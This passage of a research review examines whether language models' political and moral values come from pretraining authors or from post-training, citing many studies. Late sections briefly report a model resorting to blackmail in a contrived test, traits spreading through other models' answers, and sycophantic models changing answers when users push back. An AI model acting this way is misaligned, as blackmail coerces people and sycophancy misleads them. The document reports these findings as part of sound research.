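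In a second experiment, the models chose between outcomes such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing a nuclear war. The overall order of the 50 outcomes was very stable across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.5 times as high in one task as in another.

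Comparisons involving the Reddit post produced 39% larger changes in rank than the others. A model may draw on different writers' attitudes when it imitates different kinds of text, and survey questions would miss most of this variation. Trhlik and colleagues did not check whether the Reddit posts moved the models towards the views of real Reddit users.

Answers from several companies' models are more permissive about sex and family life than most of the world, and put less weight on authority and loyalty than the American public does. These broad tendencies are fairly reliable because they appear across different surveys and methods. Claims about small differences or exact figures deserve much less confidence, including the order of neighbouring countries, the difference between men and women, and the dollar value a model assigns to a life.

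### Do the answers match the authors'?

The table compares what is known about the five communities (Wikipedia editors, Reddit commenters, Stack Overflow answerers, open-source programmers and arXiv authors) with the Europeans whose answers Wightman and colleagues found closest to the models'.

| Trait | Authors of the favoured sources | Europeans closest to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Education | High in all five communities | The most educated |
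| Religion | Unknown for most; American scientists are much less religious than the public | The less religious |
| Sex | Mostly men, and about nine in ten among programmers | Women, by a small margin |
| Age | Young on Reddit and Stack Overflow | Depends on the model |
| Time online | Probably high | Both the most and the least online |
| Where they live | Wealthy Western countries, plus China for research papers | Northern and central Europe, and the countryside |

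The patterns for education and religion fit the idea that these authors shaped the models, and the American authors' Democratic lean fits the liberal pattern in Kirgis's results. The rest of the table gives this idea less support. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the people who spend the most time online give answers close to the models' because they wrote more of the training text, but that can't explain why people who are hardly ever online also give answers close to the models'.

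The result for women is only weak evidence against the influence of mostly male communities. Some of the questions were about gender equality and gay rights, and Wightman and colleagues think this could explain the difference. Secular male graduates might answer those questions more like the average woman than like the average man.

The obvious test is to give a model and one of these communities the same questionnaire. Nobody seems to have done this with Wikipedia editors, Reddit posters, developers or arXiv authors, although a small or unpublished study could exist.

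The closest substitute uses moral judgements posted by Reddit users. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues took 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and commenters judge whether the poster behaved badly. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post, and the researchers kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum, to reduce the chance that models would recall the original verdicts. They then asked ten models to judge each dilemma once for each human judgement it had received.

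The best single models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the commenters' by 25 percentage points on average. When the commenters were almost evenly split, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 34 points, and the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time. The models also justified their verdicts with a narrower range of values than the commenters did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 82% of all mentions, compared with 35% for the commenters' top ten.

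OpenAI's models did slightly worse when told to answer as members of the forum, with ages and sexes taken from what commenters had said about themselves, than when asked plain questions. So missing information about who the commenters were doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Russo and colleagues had no second group of people for comparison. The 25-point gap between Reddit users and the models would suggest Reddit's influence if Americans who don't use Reddit differed from the models by 40 points on the same dilemmas, but it would be evidence against that influence if they differed by only 15.

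Researchers can also infer a community's values from its text. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) used a classifier to score subreddits about American states for how much they discuss tradition. The scores correlated at 0.63 with how religious each state is. For some values and countries, however, scores from Reddit didn't match questionnaire results, perhaps because Reddit's users differ from the people who answer surveys. These scores can't replace posters' own questionnaire answers.

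Even a good match between a model and one community would be hard to interpret, because educated Westerners resemble each other. Suppose a model's answers scored 0.86 with Wikipedia editors and 0.78 with the public. That would look like the editors' influence. But if graduates from the same countries who had never edited an article also scored 0.86, editing would have nothing to do with it. The useful quantity is

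$$\Delta = A(\text{model},\text{community})-A(\text{model},\text{matched outsiders})$$

where the outsiders have the same mix of countries, ages, sexes and education as the community. No one can calculate $\Delta$ for any of the five communities without survey data from their members.

Stack Overflow and the Wikimedia Foundation could collect the data inexpensively by each adding a dozen World Values Survey questions to their regular surveys. The best questions would be ones on which a community probably disagrees with other graduates. For programmers, one might be whether governments should be allowed to monitor people's email, since developers often mention privacy. The staff of AI companies and the people who rate models' answers would need to take the same survey, since many of the staff are programmers themselves.

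## Whether models' values follow their training text

Experiments on small models show that changing the training text can change a model's stated values. For larger models, most of the evidence is correlational and can't show which writers are responsible. One of the best clues is that RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages, leans left even though its developers blocked Wikipedia, Reddit, Stack Overflow, GitHub and arXiv.

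### How the text leans

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data*, measured the politics of training text and of the models that learned from it. They chose three models whose data barely overlaps: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia, an older research model trained on The Pile. They analysed between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, mostly random samples, and left out the parts for code and mathematics.

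Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document as left, right or neutral. Their instructions equated left with Democratic or progressive views and right with Republican or conservative ones, and gave examples of partisan vocabulary such as "estate tax" and "death tax". If only one model labelled a document left or right, that label stood. If one model labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label stood.

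| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, example conversations for post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference data for post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

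Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, but around 95% of the pretraining documents are neither. Minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing got more attention in left-leaning documents, while taxation, Christianity and gun laws got more in right-leaning ones.

On 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If it made no other errors, the true left-to-right ratio for Olmo 3's pretraining mixture would be about 2.25 rather than 1.77.

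False alarms are a bigger worry because neutral documents are so common. The classifier labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, since it gave those labels to only 6% of Olmo 3's pretraining documents. But if it wrongly labelled even 1% of the neutral pages as left-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of all the pages it labelled left-leaning. The classifier did better when Ceron and colleagues tested it on 145 documents from a training dataset, but none of those documents were neutral.

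As a check, they matched web pages to 94 popular American news outlets. Of the matched documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, 85% came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence of a left lean than it appears, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) counted as left-leaning to begin with. An outlet got that label if people had judged more of its articles to be left than right, even if most were neutral. The left lean is probably real, because separate measurements of the text's policy positions also show it, but its size is uncertain.

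### How closely the answers match the text

Ceron and colleagues surveyed the models with 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement, for example, is about free childcare for at least three days a week. Each statement had six versions, including a negation and one with the opposite meaning, and the researchers combined these with 12 sets of instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agreed with every version would contradict itself, so the method does fairly well at separating opinions from a tendency to agree.

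The statements cover eight policy issues. A model's stance on an issue runs from −1 (always opposed) to +1 (always in favour). To measure the text on the same scale, another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the text's stance is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

In RefinedWeb, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, so the stance is 0.36.

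In all six datasets, more documents supported than opposed a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society. More documents opposed than supported free-market economics, spending cuts, tough policing and limits on migration. The models' answers mostly followed the same pattern.

Ceron and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each model's stances and those of its training text. The average over seven pairs of models and datasets was 0.88. The correlation was 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model and its pretraining mixture, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia and The Pile. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many unusable answers.

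Each of these correlations is based on only eight data points, one per issue. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A model that always took the left-wing side would have a stance of +1 on the four policies that Ceron and colleagues class as left-wing and −1 on the four they class as right-wing. Its stances would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb's, higher than Falcon 2's, even if it had never been trained on RefinedWeb. So Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 shows little more than that the model and the text both lean left.

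A further problem is that the pretraining datasets are so alike. Their stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and at 0.997 for RefinedWeb and The Pile. If a model $M$ has a correlation of $r_{MA}$ with dataset $A$, and $A$ has a correlation of $r_{AB}$ with dataset $B$, then the model's correlation with $B$ must lie within

$$r_{MA}\,r_{AB}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

For Falcon 2, this method gives a correlation of 0.84 to 0.91 with The Pile, a dataset Falcon 2's developers didn't use. The method therefore can't identify which of the two datasets a model learned from, let alone which source within a dataset mattered. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal".

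The results for Olmo 3's base model are more informative because it leaned in the same direction before post-training. This makes it less likely that annotators or company staff account for all of the lean. But the base model had already been through midtraining, which included text written by other companies' chatbots, so the post-training of those chatbots may have influenced it indirectly.

Other evidence suggests that moral concepts form before post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 base and post-trained models. The base models already distinguished between foundations such as care and loyalty in ways that resembled human judgements, and post-training changed only some of these distinctions. But a model can distinguish care from loyalty without giving more weight to either, and the study did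 not compare different training texts.

**Supreme Court cases.** Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data*, used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. At least 1,500 Americans had already said whether they agreed with each decision. Xu and colleagues asked eight models the same questions 30 times each. They also searched five training datasets for documents containing keywords from each case, and had Llama 3 rate each document's support for the decision from 1 to 5.

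Answers from two post-trained versions of the first OLMo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their pretraining dataset. They were significantly closer to that text than to the opinions of the Americans surveyed. This suggests that writing about court cases, much of it probably by journalists, lawyers and campaigners, doesn't simply mirror public opinion.

However, six of the eight models, including models from Google and OpenAI whose training data is unknown, correlated significantly with Dolma. The same six also correlated with two other datasets, RedPajama and OSCAR. The larger version of Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democratic voters, which was not a significant difference. Llama 3 was also both one of the models studied and the model that rated the documents. If its ratings of ambiguous documents lean toward its own views, its match with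 the text will be overstated. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between its ratings and a person's, so such errors are possible.

A simple count of documents can also fail to predict a model's preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust* (2026) tested which news sources models prefer, then counted the training documents that contained both a source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings. This is a fairly weak counterexample, since the count treats documents that criticise a source's journalistic standards the same as documents that praise them.

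### A web collection without the favoured sites

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, wanted to show that web pages alone could produce a good model, so they blocked the sites that developers usually add as separate sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv, GitHub, Stack Overflow and the discussion site Hacker News. This made the result more convincing, because Wikipedia makes up a significant part of some web datasets. It also let later developers add those sites without creating duplicates.

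Penedo and colleagues also avoided quality classifiers, because they worried about introducing bias, and instead filtered text using rules about features such as length, repetition and symbols. RefinedWeb therefore lacks the favoured sites and was built without the usual filters that select text resembling them.

Its left-to-right ratio is still 2.27, higher than that of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. The stances it contains on the eight issues are almost the same as those in The Pile, where arXiv, GitHub and pages linked from Reddit originally made up more than a quarter of the text. Other web pages also lean left, at least according to these classifiers, so the five communities' sites are not needed to explain why training text does.

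Some of the communities' writing may have survived, since blocking wikipedia.org doesn't remove copies of its articles on other sites, and programmers and scientists also write blogs. But producing the whole lean would take a lot of such text.

The favoured sites could still make the lean stronger or weaker. The Pile's higher ratio of 2.55 might come from those sites or from any of its other sources. Ceron and colleagues give one ratio for each dataset, but the same classifier could produce separate ratios for Wikipedia articles, arXiv papers and ordinary web pages to show which lean most.

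Wikipedia makes up 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. Even if all of its pages there leaned left, removing them would lower the ratio only from 1.77 to about 1.75, assuming documents of equal length.

News organisations are a more plausible source of the lean. Documents from the 94 news outlets make up at least 1.6% of RefinedWeb, and the classifier marked about 4.5% of RefinedWeb's documents as left or right. Those outlets alone may therefore supply a substantial part of the political text, although many of their articles are neutral.

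The comparison applies to RefinedWeb's text but not to Falcon 2, which was also trained on other sources. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives the mixture for the first and longest stage of training. English pages from RefinedWeb made up 69.1%, and pages in other languages 16.6%. Most of the rest came from sources that RefinedWeb leaves out, including code, arXiv papers, books and patents. Reddit made up 6.1%, Stack Exchange 0.72% and Hacker News 0.04%.

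That stage used 4.5 trillion tokens, so about 270 billion of them came from Reddit. Falcon 2's answers therefore can't show how a model would respond if it had never been trained on Reddit text.

Penedo and colleagues released models with 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion parameters trained on RefinedWeb alone. Giving these models the same 239 statements would be a cleaner test. If they leaned left on most issues, the argument about the text would extend to their answers. But they are small base models, so they might give as many unusable answers as Pythia did.

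### Text from state-controlled media

English training datasets are so similar that researchers have little variation to study. News differs much more between countries where governments control the media and countries where they don't. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this difference in six studies, reported in *State media control influences large language models*.

In one study, models answered questions about governments in the languages of many countries. Their answers were more favourable in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The researchers acknowledge that the result is only correlational. Languages also differ in how much text is available and how much attention they get during post-training.

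They then studied China in detail and, according to Fortune (2026), found more than three million Chinese-language documents in the open dataset CulturaX that matched state media. Several Claude and GPT models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that their training data included this text. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English.

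Reproducing a phrase doesn't show that the phrase changed a model's opinions. The difference between languages could also come from other Chinese text, such as posts by people who support the government or avoid criticising it. Waight and colleagues tested the effect more directly by training an open-weight model further on state media. They write on the politics site Good Authority that none of their studies could prove the claim alone, but that the studies together make a compelling argument.

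That seems fair, and this is the best evidence here that an identifiable group of writers can influence commercial models. But state media is unusually well placed to do so, because many outlets print the same coordinated text, all supporting the same government. Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's users argue with one another, so their text is likely to influence a model's answers less consistently.

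### Experiments that change the text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each of six sets of text of about the same size. Three sets contained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets, and three matching sets came from Reddit. The left and right Reddit sets came from partisan subreddits, while the "centre" set came from subreddits that weren't about politics. Before training, the researchers removed posts that a classifier judged hateful.

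They measured the results with the political compass test, which has 62 statements and gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to +10 (conservative or right). RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it sentences with a blank where "agree" or "disagree" would go and compared the probabilities it gave to such words.

Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's side, whether left or right. In the largest shift that Feng and colleagues highlight, training on left-leaning subreddits changed RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, or 6 points on a 20-point scale. Most shifts were much smaller, and training on more partisan text or for longer did not push the scores to the extremes.

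Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social views by an average of 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. News had the larger effect on economic views, with an average change of 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. One of the three Reddit sets shifted social views by 6 points, which alone would bring the Reddit average to at least 2 if direction were ignored. Shifts in opposite directions therefore probably cancel out in the 1.60 figure and, if so, it understates how far individual models moved.

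The models may partly have learned how people argue rather than what they believe. Political forums contain a lot of disagreement, and training on them could make a model more likely to predict "disagree". If most of the test's statements express conservative views, that model would appear to have moved left. This can't explain why right-leaning text generally moved models to the right, so the opinions in the text probably had some effect too.

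The differences also appeared in a practical task, hate speech detection. Feng and colleagues trained all the RoBERTa models for this task on the same examples. On hate speech against Black people, the model trained earlier on left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning model scored 85.1 and the right-leaning model scored 86.9.

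In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one GPT-2 model on about 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They inferred each user's party from the politicians the user followed. They had each model complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times and used a classifier to measure how positive the completions were.

Researchers tested which party's model was more positive about each of 30 public figures and social groups, then compared the results with a national survey. The results matched the survey 97% of the time, compared with 70% for always guessing the Democrats. The most likely words to follow "Dr. Fauci is a" included "hero" for the Democratic model and "liar" for the Republican one.

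Those models had already learned from ordinary web text before they were trained on tweets. But Jiang and colleagues also trained models from scratch on the tweets alone, and these were right about 91% of the time with the same kind of prompt. Their attitudes must therefore have come from the tweets.

The models did not need to generalise much to do this. Between 65% and 70% of the tweets they generated appeared word for word in the training data. A search of the tweets for people's surnames, scored by how positive the matching tweets were, got 28 of the 30 items right, about one fewer than the best models. It is also much easier to identify which party is more positive than to match the size of its preferences.

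Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards and trained them heavily on partisan text. In a commercial model's training data, the same posts would be mixed with trillions of other tokens. The effect of a community that supplies 1% of the text might be about a hundredth as large, too small to notice, or larger than that if few other sources discuss the same subject. Neither experiment varied the share of partisan text in a realistic mixture, which would be needed to predict Reddit's influence on a model like Falcon 2.

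### Testing a single source

The table ranks the studies from the weakest evidence of cause and effect to the strongest. In the lower rows, researchers had more control over what the model learned from.

| Evidence | What differed | Does it isolate a source? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues; Ceron and colleagues | Existing models and datasets | No |
| RefinedWeb and The Pile | Which sites the developers included | Only the blocked sites as a group, and only for the text |
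| Waight and colleagues' comparisons of languages | The language of the question | Partly, for state media |
| Waight and colleagues' additional training | State media added to one model's training | Yes, for state media |
| Jiang and colleagues; Feng and colleagues | The political side of the training text | Twitter, news and partisan parts of Reddit |

Feng and colleagues come closest to testing one of the five communities, Reddit, but they chose subreddits for their politics, so their results don't show how training on Reddit as a whole affects a model. None of these studies isolates the effect of Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, open-source code or arXiv on a model's stated values.

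*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a method that would work for any of these sources. It requires a model whose developers have published its training data in order, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers would:

1. Load a checkpoint from partway through pretraining.
2. Edit the batches of text that came next, for instance by replacing all the Wikipedia articles with other web pages on the same subjects.
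3. Repeat that part of the training with the edited text.
4. Give the same survey to the new model and to the original model from the same point in training.

If $V$ is a model's score on the survey, the effect of the change is

$$V(\text{model with edited text})-V(\text{original model})$$

Starting from a checkpoint takes much less compute than training a new model from the beginning. But the model has already learned from earlier Wikipedia articles by then, so removing only the later ones may understate Wikipedia's total effect.

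The effect of a small source would be hard to measure by removing it. If Wikipedia supplies 0.04% of the text, a run of 100 billion tokens contains only about 40 million Wikipedia tokens. Removing them might change survey answers less than chance differences between training runs do. Researchers would probably learn more by raising Wikipedia's share to several levels, such as 1%, 5% and 20%, and measuring how the answers change. Repeating each run with the text in a different order would show how much of the change is due to chance.

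*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) offers a way to save more money by running many experiments inside one pretraining run. The researchers added the text for their experiments to the training data of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and its overall training hardly differed from the original's. This should work well for experiments on unrelated subjects, but it is less suitable for comparing sources of values. Wikipedia and Reddit, for example, could both affect answers about religion, and a single model would show only their combined effect.

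## What post-training contributes to models' values

Tuning a base model on example answers can change its positions on political questions within the first tenth of the run. The people, rules and models behind post-training may therefore explain a model's stated values better than the people who wrote its pretraining text do. But differences between base models can survive identical post-training, so post-training does not fully explain those values either.

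Post-training usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on example conversations, and it learns to predict the answers as it earlier learned to predict web pages. In preference training, people or models pick the better of two answers, and the training makes similar answers more likely. Developers often use a reward model for this, which is a separate model that learns from those choices to give any answer a score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the idealised result:

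$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the model gave answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one model supports a carbon tax in 60% of its answers and another in 30%, and the reward multiplies the odds of support by four. The first model ends up at 86% and the second at 63%. Support rises sharply in both, but the second model still supports the tax much less often. So in theory both the starting model and the reward matter, and only experiments can show how much.

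### Before and after tuning

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 Pew survey questions. It used essentially the same 0-to-1 score that Liu and colleagues later used for countries. The base models were closest to moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic people. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-off, educated and less religious people.

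| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model's scores are lower for all four groups, but they fall less for richer and more liberal people. Part of the reason is that text-davinci-003 had lost nearly all variety in its answers, giving one option a probability above 99% on most questions. Its approval of Joe Biden was also above 99%, higher than in any large group of Americans. This kind of tuning could help explain why so many commercial models have profiles that few people share.

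AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models and was still scored as more similar to poorer Americans (0.813) than to richer ones (0.790). Tuning therefore doesn't automatically make a model resemble wealthy liberals. But Santurkar and colleagues had to rely on the companies' incomplete descriptions of their models, and one of AI21's supposed base models may already have been tuned.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most tests placed most of the models left of centre, but the Nolan Test classed most of them as centrists. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored near the centre on the same tests, which might suggest that tuning creates the lean.

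However, the base models' scores were about what random answers would produce. About 42% of their responses were invalid, and when Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed with the automated reading of their answers only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for chat models. A model whose answers contradict each other will score near the centre whatever views its training text contains. Rozado rightly called this part of the study inconclusive.

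Olmo 3 gives a better comparison because researchers can test it at each stage of training. Its base model already leaned left, though Ceron and colleagues found no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policy issues. On five issues, the stance in the fine-tuning data was significantly stronger than in the pretraining text. For this model, tuning probably strengthened an existing lean rather than creating one.

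Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' views on Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. This is weak evidence against the idea that those views come from post-training, because example conversations can affect how a model answers questions about the cases even if they rarely discuss them.

### Following a model through tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested copies saved at several points during post-training. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

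Each model was fine-tuned on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real people's prompts with answers from GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains machine-generated tasks with answers from text-davinci-003, the model whose answers showed 99% approval of Biden. Neither dataset was made to teach political views.

Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The datasets differ in the same way, since 72% of WildChat's examples related to the test questions were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Both runs began with the same base model, so the fine-tuning data must have caused the difference. Some of Alpaca's effect may be a habit of agreeing rather than an opinion on immigration,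 because generated answers like Alpaca's tend to be too agreeable.

Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed the models less, but on climate change, two of the three training methods raised the supportive share by 20 and 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that preference training rarely realigns a model's values is therefore a little too strong.

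Preference training usually has a small effect because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in style, so the model learns little from them about which side to take. The researchers therefore had a Qwen model write 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, a common method called direct preference optimisation raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. Another method, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect.

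Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* also suggests that fine-tuning is the most important step. Gemini models given only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the released versions on safety tests. The researchers warn against assuming this holds for other companies' models, and did not test political or moral opinions.

### Who supplies the signals

Companies seldom describe the annotators who write and rank answers. Santurkar and colleagues cite one exception, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early tuned model. Its annotators were mostly young, college-educated, and white or Southeast Asian, and almost none were 65 or over.

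The annotators' education is consistent with the tuned models' resemblance to graduates. Their age also seems consistent with the tuned models' poor match to older Americans, but the base models, which no annotator had influenced, matched older Americans poorly too. The study compared the models only with people in the United States, so it could not have detected a resemblance to people in Southeast Asia. Many Reddit users and programmers are also young graduates. OpenAI has not published who annotated for its commercial models.

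Developers also write principles for how a model should behave, and they can have another model use them to compare answers. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and an early version drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A principle against discrimination could change answers about gay rights or immigration without mentioning either. The few people who draft such a document may have far more influence per word than anyone who writes for Wikipedia. But there is much less evidence about how principles affect a model's answers to survey questions than about how example answers affect them.

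Other companies' models now write many of the example answers used in fine-tuning. Those in Olmo 3's data came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. Rozado suggested that ChatGPT's political leanings had spread to other models in this way, though he doubted that all 24 chat models he tested had learned from enough ChatGPT text to explain their similar leanings.

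Google DeepMind tested whether a model picks up traits from other models' answers. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on several models' answers to 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts. Whether the trained model doubted that the year was really 2026 or resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario largely depended on which model wrote the answers, but whether it expressed negative emotion did not.

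For date confusion, the researchers then looked at the 7% of prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's mostly removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. No one has tested whether political values spread in the same way, but if they do, a developer could delete every political conversation and still pass on the other model's politics.

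Generated answers also make it harder to separate the influence of pretraining authors from that of tuners, because the model that generated them had its own pretraining text. For example, Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, which belongs to the GPT-3 family, whose first model was trained partly on pages linked from Reddit. A developer who excludes Reddit but tunes on Alpaca might still pass on a little of the taste of the Reddit users who shared those links.

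### How much depends on the developer

If the people who build a model determine its values, models from different companies should have different values. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its description was.

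American models questioned in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models questioned in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

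These differences are good evidence that models vary by company, but the study's title claims more. Buyl and colleagues did not measure any developer's ideology, and they say they did not aim to identify causes. Companies choose pretraining text as well as tuning data, so a Chinese company's model may differ because it was trained on more text by Chinese authors. The models' ratings of their own descriptions may also differ because some models rate more strictly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to xAI's than to Google's, which is hard to explain by the politics of the companies' staff.

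The results also seem to conflict with Haslett and colleagues' finding that Chinese models answer moral questions more like Americans. But their questions were mainly about personal conduct, and a Chinese company has more reason to control what its model writes about Xi Jinping than about divorce.

Developers could change a model's politics on purpose. Rozado made one version of GPT-3.5 lean left with 7.6 million tokens of fine-tuning text and another lean right with 6.8 million. Each set was about a millionth the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. He cautions that his results don't show that companies do this deliberately.

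### What survives from pretraining

Christian and colleagues found that even reward models, which are supposed to represent people's preferences, keep some of the values of the models they are built from. They examined ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, using prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama models to words about individual goals, such as "freedom". Small Gemma and Llama models that had only been pretrained showed the same difference.

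The researchers then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical preference data. The gap narrowed with more data, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. These runs started from tuned versions of the models, so the companies' earlier tuning may have contributed to the gaps. The test of the pretrained models is therefore the more important evidence, but it can't show which authors are responsible because the companies haven't released the pretraining text.

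In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Jiao and colleagues added generated moral reflections to some models' pretraining text, then fine-tuned those models and ordinary ones in the same way. The models trained with the reflections from the start followed a written constitution better. Adding the reflections only at the end of pretraining had a weaker effect and did not change the models' value priorities.

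Cam, Radmard and colleagues similarly report in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining on text about badly behaved AI systems made models behave worse, and that the effect persisted through post-training. Both groups used text directly about how an AI should or might behave, so a Wikipedia article or a Reddit thread would probably have a weaker effect.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) is better evidence for the influence of tuning. It examined which moral and factual questions lead a model to change its answer when a user pushes back. Models tuned in different ways from the same base changed their answers on different questions, and the base model was the worst predictor of which ones. The base was a much better predictor for five versions of Olmo 3 trained without supervised fine-tuning, which again suggests that supervised fine-tuning overwrites more than later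 training does.

### Added, or only made visible?

A value that first appears after post-training may still have come from the people who wrote the pretraining text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, post-training partly determines which authors the model resembles. Examples of patient, well-organised explanations might bring out a character that resembles the people who write such explanations online, including in its politics. The people who answer questions on Stack Overflow or "Explain Like I'm Five" could then have much more influence than their share of the text suggests. This is speculation, but researchers could test it.

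They could pretrain two models that differ only in one source, such as the amount of Reddit text, and tune copies of each on the same two sets of examples. If $V_{bt}$ is the survey score of base model $b$ after tuning set $t$, the average effects are

$$\text{pretraining}=\frac{(V_{11}+V_{12})-(V_{21}+V_{22})}{2},\qquad \text{tuning}=\frac{(V_{11}+V_{21})-(V_{12}+V_{22})}{2}$$

One of the tuning sets should contain only opinion-free tasks, such as arithmetic and formatting, to show whether tuning adds values or only makes them visible. If the two models gave coherent but different answers after that tuning, the difference must have come from the pretraining text. If a lean appeared only after tuning on ordinary conversations, those conversations probably added it. People, or several unrelated models, should write the opinion-free examples, because Google DeepMind's results suggest that a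 single model's traits could pass to the tuned models even through answers that seem unrelated to those traits.
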